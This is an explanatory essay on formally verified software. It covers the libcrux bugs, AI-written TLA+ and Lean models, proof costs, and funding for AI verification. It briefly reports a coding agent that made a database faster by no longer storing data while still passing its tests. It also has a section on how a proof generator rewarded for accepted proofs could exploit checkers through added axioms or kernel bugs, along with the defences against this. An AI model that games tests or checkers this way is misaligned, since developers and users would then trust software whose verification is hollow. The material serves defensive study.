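*Verification Theatre* (Nadim Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were inside the verification boundary, in the part that the proofs cover. Kobeissi has a commercial interest, because he works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software and has since released a rival to hpke-rs. But he published the faulty lines of code,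 so anyone can check them.

#### A fault in unverified code

One of the nine faults was in libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. A signature contains a list of numbers, and software that checks the signature must reject it if any of them is too large. In one version of the standard, every number must be below 130,994 in size, and the format can't store one above 131,072. As Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains, libcrux had doubled a constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. No stored number can be that large, so the check never rejected anything.

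Honest signers never produce numbers above the correct limit, but a dishonest signer could make a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. Two computers could then disagree about whether a message is genuine. Cryspen fixed the fault in March 2026.

The project listed 27 modules for verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. The top-level code that creates and checks signatures was not on the list. A user who read that the library was verified could easily have assumed this code had a proof.

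#### A fault inside the boundary

ML-KEM, a related standard for agreeing on a secret key, rounds numbers to save space. To recover an approximate value from a stored number y of d bits, a program multiplies y by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number arithmetic, the formula is

(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down gives the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports that the formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ when dividing by 2ᵈ. The value 1,664 belongs in the compression formula, where it is half the divisor, 3,329, rounded down. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

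The Rust code used the right formula, so users got correct results. An attempt to prove that the code met this specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant module without checking its proof, while the documentation listed the module as verified. The mistake had been in the specification since August 2024.

For d = 11, both formulas give 0 when y = 0 and 2 when y = 1, so Symbolic Software exaggerates when it says that they disagree on every input.

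The three remaining faults inside the boundary were a missing step in the encryption specification, a lemma claiming that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, and a definition of multiplication that computed x × x instead of x × y. Symbolic Software argues that this last fault undermines every proof that uses the definition, which seems too strong because the project had hidden the definition from the SMT solver. The solver worked instead from axioms that correctly describe the processor's multiplication. But the definition contradicts those axioms, so a later proof that used both could prove any statement, even a false one.

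Symbolic Software doesn't report that any of these four faults made the running program compute a wrong result.

#### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied for Cryspen on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", but the paper did not yet include the four faults inside the boundary. He also wrote that libcrux is still a pre-release library and that parts of it have no proof. Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to be more precise about this.

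Bhargavan took responsibility for one bug. The bug was in a fallback routine for ARM processors that lack certain instructions, and it corrupted the results of SHA-3, a function that many cryptographic methods use. As a result, the same starting value produced different keys on different computers. He had tested the code only on newer machines, which never ran that routine.

Bhargavan also listed what libcrux users have to trust, including the Rust compiler, the system libraries, the tool that translates Rust for the verifier, and the verifier itself. Cryspen tests libcrux on only a few common platforms and doesn't prove that the compiled code is free of timing leaks. Bhargavan advises anyone worried about such leaks to contact the company before using the library.

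Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still holds, but only in a narrow sense, because the faults found later were in specifications and proofs. He also writes that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. But Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic process that turned on checking for the slower modules, including one that the documentation listed as fully verified. If that is right, part of the problem is that Cryspen didn't run its own proofs, which is much easier to fix than a limit of formal methods.

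Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon Web Services' verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. A libcrux advisory credits Kobeissi with first reporting one of the bugs, an unnecessary step in key generation.

### Where earlier studies found bugs

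Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, was similar. Firefox and Linux use code generated from its verified programs. The library has about 135,000 lines of this code and 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in their specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, although it makes up only 1.3% of the total.

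In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Through testing and reading the code, they found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs
- 3 in specifications
- 2 in the verification tools.

None of the bugs was in the proved protocols. Some could still crash a server or give a client wrong data, and one of the tool bugs caused the tool to report a successful verification when the prover had crashed.

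The strongest evidence that proofs remove bugs comes from compilers. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in various compilers, including GCC. CompCert, the verified compiler, also translated some programs wrongly, but the causes were in parts without a proof. Most were in the stage that first reads the C code. Another was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of numbers inside certain instructions, so CompCert could produce instructions the processor doesn't have.

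After CompCert's developers fixed these faults, Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time and found no further wrong translations. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its optimiser, the part that rewrites code to run faster. They found none in CompCert's optimiser, which had been proved correct.

### When an AI writes the formal model

Language models add a new way for a proof to fail to cover the real program. A developer can ask a model to describe existing code in Lean and then prove that the description is correct. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude had formalised one of the company's software packages this way and produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, since anyone can confirm a bug in the original code. But a proof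 that the description has no bugs is weak evidence that the program has none, because the AI may have left out an error path or assumed that two operations never overlap. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but this distinction is valid regardless of their commercial interest.

SysMoBench, a benchmark, measures how large this gap is. It gives a language model the source code of one of eleven real systems and asks for a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. Four sets of checks follow:

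1. Does the formal model compile?
2. Can a tool run it without errors?
3. Does it conform to the code?
4. Does it satisfy the properties that the system should have?

For the third check, the benchmark records real runs of the system and splits them into single steps, each with a starting state, an action and a resulting state. A tool then tests whether the formal model allows that action to lead from the first state to the second.

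*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, from SIGOPS, reports that the leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties. Asked to model Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, Claude reproduced a formal model from the appendix of a well-known paper. Etcd uses the method from that paper, but what Claude produced had little to do with Etcd's own code.

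Claude Sonnet made a mistake in its formal model of ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both. If a candidate needed three votes, it could win in the model with two current votes and one that a server had already withdrawn.

The other mistake in the formal model involved messages from a later election round. A real server that receives one updates its own round number and then processes the message. In the model, a server in round 1 could not process a message from round 2, although servers receive such messages in every election.

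A proof that something bad never happens may succeed because the formal model leaves out the program behaviour that goes wrong. It is less dangerous for the model to include behaviour the program doesn't have. As long as the model also allows everything the program can do, the proof still covers the program, and the extra behaviour at worst causes false alarms.

These scores are for language models working without tools. The SysMoBench team says its agent, Specula, now gets full scores for conformance and properties on the same tasks. This is a large improvement, but the team built both the agent and the benchmark. The conformance check also covers only the steps that occur in recorded runs, so in one test it couldn't assess an operation that no run had used.

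### Ways to connect the proof to the program

#### Mechanical translation

A conventional program, rather than a language model, can translate the code. If it translates an operation wrongly, its developers can fix every future translation by correcting the rule for that operation. Researchers can also prove the translator correct by showing that each rule preserves the meaning of the code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project in which a tool called Aeneas translates Rust into Lean and AI agents then write some of the proofs.

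A translator that has no proof of its own is part of the trusted base. Cryspen's translator, hax, changes Rust code in 35 stages, none of which has a proof. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) constructed five programs that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning, but contain security gaps that verification doesn't reveal. One gap concerns sums too large for their data type. The translated program stops with an error, as Rust programs normally do during testing, but in the version that users run, the number may silently wrap around. The proof therefore doesn't describe what happens if other code breaks the proof's precondition.

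Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* acknowledges that hax gives real guarantees for simple loops and arithmetic with clear limits. Kobeissi designed the five programs to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often those weaknesses occur in practice.

#### Differential testing

Developers can run the formal version and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. This can't prove the two are equivalent, but it takes little effort and can find mistakes quickly. In the libcrux case, a single comparison at d = 1 and y = 0 would have exposed the wrong constant. The method works only if the formal version is executable, and it may miss differences that appear only on rare inputs.

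#### Proofs about compiled code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the main implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs assume the correctness of about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor.

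The trusted part is tiny compared with the proofs, but still about three times as long as seL4's 8,700 lines of C. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved the altered version insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude some real faults.

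Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proofs cover the code for one platform, Linux on 64-bit ARM processors, and assume that the low-level cryptographic routines are correct. The proofs therefore do not rule out a fault in one of those routines, like the faults in libcrux.

Some developers are trying to verify the routines themselves. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library in assembly code for six processor families. For each routine, a Lean proof shows that the code computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secrets, as far as the processor model describes timing. Language models wrote the code, the proofs and the specifications, and people reviewed only the specifications. These include the processor models, so an error that reviewers miss in one of them could affect every routine for that processor.

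### The checker as a target

A hostile generator, or one rewarded for every accepted proof, can search for flaws in the checker. The table lists the main weaknesses in general terms.

| Weakness | Defence |
|---|---|
| The proof depends on an axiom that its author added | List all axioms behind the theorem and reject any that aren't on an approved list |
| The file contains a statement that the tool accepts without proof, or changes what the theorem means | Compare the finished theorem with a trusted copy and recheck the whole proof |
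| The kernel has a soundness bug, so it accepts a proof of a false statement | Check the proof with another kernel |

An audit of axioms has to be independent of the file it examines. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) proposed a checker that would recheck exported proofs and record the axioms behind each one. He argued that it shouldn't rely on Lean's built-in command for listing axioms, because that command is part of the user interface and could have bugs.

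*ProofGate* reports such an audit of 635 published proofs that two AI systems wrote for mathematics problems. It found no unproved statements and no added axioms, except for a permitted group that makes a proof rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. But the systems' developers had chosen which proofs to release, and nobody had asked the systems to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about a hostile generator.

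Lean files can also run code while Lean processes them, so the absence of error messages is not enough to trust a proof from an untrusted author. *SafeVerify* therefore compares a submitted file with its specification and looks for added axioms and other manipulation. Lean's comparator similarly takes a trusted file with the statement to prove, checks that the submission proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and has the kernel recheck the proof. Lean's leaderboard for AI-written proofs accepts only solutions that pass the comparator.

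Soundness bugs are rare, but they do occur. Agda is another proof assistant, and its developers keep a public list of reported proofs of false statements. At one count, 74 reports were closed and 9 were open. Slides from Lean (2026) list a reference kernel in C++ and three independent ones, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel through a public website. Checking a proof with several kernels protects well against programming mistakes in one of them, but less well against a mistake in the logical rules they all implement.

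### How much risk remains

The risk from the checker is probably small for anyone who takes these precautions, most of which require only computing time. No bug in the studies by Fonseca, Yang and Kobeissi came from a kernel that accepted a false proof. All three studies covered work by people, though, and a model searching for flaws in the checker might be far more persistent than a person.

The layers below the program are also reasonably safe for most users, because millions of other programs rely on the same compilers and processors, which helps expose their bugs. Rare combinations of these layers, such as the ARM computers on which libcrux corrupted SHA-3, deserve more suspicion.

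Most of the known bugs were in the code around the verified part, which a proof does nothing to improve. Conventional testing is the obvious remedy, and it complements proofs because each finds faults the other misses. When Apple verified its own code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that caused wrong results only in rare cases. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), tests would probably have missed it. Apple still concluded that the strongest assurance comes from combining formal verification with conventional methods.

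The remaining risk therefore depends mainly on how much of the system is outside the boundary. A cryptographic routine takes some bytes and returns others, so little code is left outside. In the clinic's booking system, the proof might cover the rules for appointments but not the web server, the database or the login service. An attacker who can't break the rules will target those other parts instead. A verified operating-system kernel can limit the damage, as seL4 did on the Little Bird, but only if the designers have kept the parts separate.

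## What it costs and who would use it

The usual reference point for how much work a proof takes is seL4, the operating-system kernel that separated the programs on the Little Bird helicopter. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that in 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and, at about 220 working days a year, half a day of expert work for every line of code.

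Costs probably rise faster than the size of the program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines earlier findings that the effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, that proof length grows with the square of specification length, and that specification length grows in proportion to the code. If seL4 counts as 10,000 lines, a program of n lines would take about

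20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

The formula gives about 600 person-years for the compression library zlib, which has 55,000 lines, and 320 million for Linux, which has 40 million lines. The evidence for the formula is thin, because it comes from a single reference project and measurements of parts of seL4. seL4's developers also thought the 20 person-years could come down to 8. Splitting a program up would reduce the estimate too. 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years in one piece, but only 200 as ten separate pieces of 10,000 lines, if nobody had to prove anything about how the pieces fit together.

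### Which part of the work AI removes

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Writing proofs takes PhD-level training, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could do it for a system like seL4. He expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years, after which nobody would need to read AI-written code, just as nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces.

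Results from 2026 mostly support his claim about price. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in a few weeks for Anthropic and Theorem's study of 123 libraries. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, that would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, since its proofs are long-winded and "exits normally" is a far weaker property than the one proved for seL4.

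For a closer comparison, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar project had taken three people five months by hand. That is a speed-up of several hundred times, far above the 3 to 10 times that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives as the most plausible range for the next few years. But the report is second-hand and covers only one protocol, and the earlier project had already shown that a proof was possible. Category Labs more modestly guesses that agents would cut the work on its proof of Monad's fee rules from four person-weeks to less than one.

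Even when AI writes the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal version matches what they meant. Tolmach and Klaus report that their firm now attempts proofs that would have been infeasible a few years ago, and that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Suppose specification is 10% of a project's cost and proof is 90%. If AI makes proofs 100 times cheaper, the project still costs 10.9% of the original amount, and even free proofs would only reduce that to 10%.

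Kleppmann's forecast about adoption has not come true so far. In a survey by TestMu AI, which has a commercial interest in software testing, 81% of software teams admitted to merging AI-written code they didn't fully understand. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 55% review such code by hand, 51% pass it to a quality-assurance team, and only 41% run automated checks before merging it. The article doesn't mention proofs.

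A year is too short to refute a forecast for "the foreseeable future". Kleppmann also correctly expected the difficulty to move to specifications. He was probably too optimistic when he suspected that culture would soon be the main obstacle, because a team that wants proofs still has to work out what its software should do.

### Keeping a proof valid

A proof may need more work whenever the software's requirements change. Suppose the clinic has proved that no doctor ever has two appointments at the same time, and then starts offering group sessions. The old invariant is now wrong. Someone has to write a new one and prove that every function that changes a booking preserves it. Any proof that used the old invariant may also fail, even though much of the code may not have changed.

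A proof can also fail when neither the requirements nor the code has changed. A new version of a solver may fail to find a proof that the old one found, as happened to several Verus projects. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a study based on interviews with 30 people who verify software in industry and universities, identified proof maintenance as an obstacle that earlier research had largely overlooked.

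Few figures exist for the effort of repairing a proof, but *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives one. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. Seven years earlier, he had proved that some memory-copying routines were correct. The code hadn't changed, but the latest prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days and had put it off for years. In 2026 he gave a coding agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof. With a few high-level hints, the agent repaired the proof in about an hour.

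He then asked the agent to make the proof easier to check. The agent lowered the time limit from 600 seconds to 120 and got the proof to pass at a less demanding prover setting. Running the prover took up most of the time in these sessions, and it is probably much cheaper than running a large language model.

This kind of repair suits an agent well, because the prover identifies each check that fails and the assertions already in the code record why the code is correct. But this is a single case from a company that sells the prover, and Ochem knew from the start that the code was right. For the clinic's group sessions, a failed proof might mean that the code or the new invariant is wrong, or that the prover needs a hint. An agent can add a hint on its own, but somebody has to know what the clinic wants to fix the code or the invariant.

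### Why proofs are hard to sell

Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* grew out of a talk in late 2024, before agents could do much of the proving. It describes years of sales calls, most of which ended without a project. One problem was that a proof has little value to a client until its main theorem is finished, and Galois could sometimes offer only the opening definitions for the money clients first had in mind. When it asked for four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients didn't call back. Tests are easier to sell because the first few already find bugs.

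Many clients also saw no value in fewer bugs. Even companies that build things that fly or drive had often already accounted for the cost of flaws or designed the system to survive them. One maker of high-assurance systems believed its products were already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't affect sales. The company did need compliance testing to sell its product. Its engineers had to write millions of tests, largely by hand, and a proof would not have spared them that work.

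Those who did want a proof had trouble understanding what they were buying. For a proof about AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats. Such caveats tend to disappear as a result passes from engineers to managers to the publicity department, which may announce that the system has no bugs. Prices were also hard to predict. Galois first proved part of LibCrypto correct for a fixed set of key sizes. Extending the theorem to every size took nearly as much work as the original proof, though it had looked like a small step.

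Cheaper proofs would solve the problem of timing and make a bad estimate less costly, but they wouldn't make a client care about correctness. Kleppmann points out that users, not the developer, bear much of the cost of bugs. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw, and an attack would cost the company $50,000 and its customers $1 million. A proof that excludes the flaw is worth $105,000 to the company and its customers together but only $5,000 to the company, so the company won't pay $20,000 for it.

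AI also makes software flaws more expensive. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used AI to turn a known Linux flaw into an attack that gives full control of the computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000. A company that estimated the cost of its bugs when attacks required rare skills may need to revise that estimate.

In the essay *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, the developer Lawson (2026) observes that AI has made bugs almost free to find, yet everyday software so far doesn't seem any more polished. Managers want visible features, and nobody gets credit for preventing an incident. Some advocates of secure program synthesis concede that a start-up with four employees can only hope to survive long enough to worry about a breach next year. One of them founded a company that reviewed code with formal methods, then moved the company to other products, partly because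 ordinary software was so hard to specify.

Developers may not use verified software even when somebody else has paid to develop it. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol behind secure web connections, took ten years to develop. Few applications use it, and switching from the popular OpenSSL library would mean rewriting the parts of an application that call OpenSSL.

### Whether specifications speed up development

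Advocates respond by promoting speed instead of safety. They argue that a specification gives a coding agent a precise plan, so the agent should need fewer attempts and less supervision. The specification also serves as documentation, and a failed proof shows when it is out of date. A proof could even allow riskier changes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed its tests. If a theorem had required the database to return what users put in, the checker would have rejected that version, and the agent could have kept looking for a legitimate improvement. Lorica's example of such a theorem is lean-zip's round-trip theorem, which leaves open how the compressor works.

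The best evidence that verification can lead to faster code comes from Amazon Web Services. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that verification gave engineers there the confidence to try aggressive optimisations, and that fixing the bugs it exposed often made the code faster. Fiat Cryptography also gave Google faster code for Curve25519, though some of that gain came from handwritten parts. Both cases involve heavily used code written by experts, where a small gain in speed is worth a lot of money.

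Chiari (2025) studied industrial users of Dezyne, a formal-methods framework that Philips and Thermo-Fisher use, and found that formal methods didn't disrupt their existing processes. This answers the objection that adopting formal methods is disruptive, but it doesn't show that they shorten development time.

Some results count against the claim. In the VeriContest benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote working code less often when it was given a formal specification along with the prose description, and AxDafny's verified programs were often too slow to use. None of these studies makes the comparison a manager would need, which is how long similar teams take to build the same product with and without formal specifications. Without that comparison, the reply is a plausible hypothesis supported by a few good examples.

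### What the same money buys elsewhere

Galois advises clients to start with cheap methods, such as code review, tests and then fuzzing. For the price of a proof, a company can often apply several of these methods to several parts of its system.

#### Memory-safe languages

For new software, a memory-safe language is the obvious choice because the compiler checks every version at no extra cost. How much it helps depends on the software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. But according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), NOVA, an AI system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 4% were errors in memory handling or calculation.

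This is probably because many of these projects already use memory-safe languages. Most of NOVA's findings in C and C++ were memory errors, while most in PHP, Java and Python were access-control flaws, which let users do things they have no right to do. Switching to a memory-safe language would therefore help a lot with an image decoder written in C but little with a booking system written in Python. Palo Alto Networks hasn't named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check its figures.

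#### Fuzzing and AI code review

Fuzzing is cheap once someone has written a test, but it mainly finds crashes. Only 8% of NOVA's findings belonged to the kinds that fuzzers are good at. To compare ways of finding the rest, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four methods on 21 known logic bugs, all with the model Claude Mythos 5. Besides review and fuzzing, it tried symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values and has a solver work out which inputs lead where. It also had the model write informal correctness proofs, which are arguments in ordinary language that no proof checker examines. Help Net Security reports the results:

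| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the violated invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs gave different results in the faulty and the repaired program. In the last row, the model had identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

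Models may have found some of the bugs by remembering them. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2, a newer model than the one in the table, found 15 of the 21 bugs by review, including ten of the twelve that at least one model had recalled but only five of the nine that none had. Claude Opus 4.5 had found just one of those nine, so better recall doesn't explain all of the improvement.

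The invariant was surprisingly useful even without any Lean or Rocq, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget. A company that has written down its rules can get much of the benefit by having a model look for violations, though it won't know in advance which rule the code breaks. It may never need a formal proof unless it wants assurance that no violations remain.

Fuzzing may be more useful than its row in the table suggests. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which a language model writes the invariants as assertions in the code. The fuzzer then favours inputs that come closer to violating an assertion, instead of just looking for crashes. On two other sets of bugs, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more than leading AI agents did.

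#### Repairing what the search finds

Finding a vulnerability worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars, by Help Net Security's account of Mythos, and fixing it adds to that cost. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test at Northwestern University with 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model in the test stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix. One patch for the programming language PHP reported an error whenever the input looked unusual, which also broke legitimate uses.

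The patched code could also be proved not to crash, so ruling out that patch requires a specification of what the function should do. Lawson adds that agents tend to fix bugs one at a time with small additions until the code is tangled, and are bad at noticing that a simpler design would remove all of those bugs.

### Who is paying

Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to verify software with AI. Two of them, Axiom and Harmonic, started with mathematics. The table combines figures from The Indian Express and Inc. Russia.

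| Company | Funding | Work on software |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion | Training its mathematical prover to verify code |
| Harmonic | $295 million in total, with a valuation of $1.45 billion | An agent, Aristotle, that handles C and the chip-design language Verilog; Nvidia and other chipmakers are testing it |
| &Truth | $70 million | A tool meant to verify programs in any language |

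Axiom had about 20 employees when it reached that valuation, so the valuation reflects investors' hopes more than sales. Cade Metz of The New York Times counts Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI among the start-ups with the same aim. Logical Intelligence's provers work on the Ethereum Foundation's cryptographic code.

Some people with long experience of verification are wary. Antithesis, a software-testing company run by Will Wilson, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. Apple, which verified its cryptographic library, is cautious about updating it because each audit takes a long time.

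Start-ups also have little reason to verify free software. If someone proved OpenSSL correct, all its users would benefit, but its maintainers would do most of the work, so public agencies and charities are the natural source of money. DARPA paid for HACMS and SafeDocs. It has also backed the rival approach of finding and repairing vulnerabilities automatically, through a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. ARIA, a British research agency, set up the Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple, whose proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI goes well beyond proofs about programs.

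Lean depends on a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization. Its chief architect, Leo de Moura, also works for Amazon Web Services, according to Lorica. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit ran the proof through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

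Much less money goes to obtaining specifications. In early 2026, some advocates of secure program synthesis wrote that, as far as they could tell, none of the companies built on mathematical provers was working on this. Convergent Research, the parent of the Lean organisation, was setting up another non-profit to do so, led by Mike Dodds of Galois, and it was still raising the funds.
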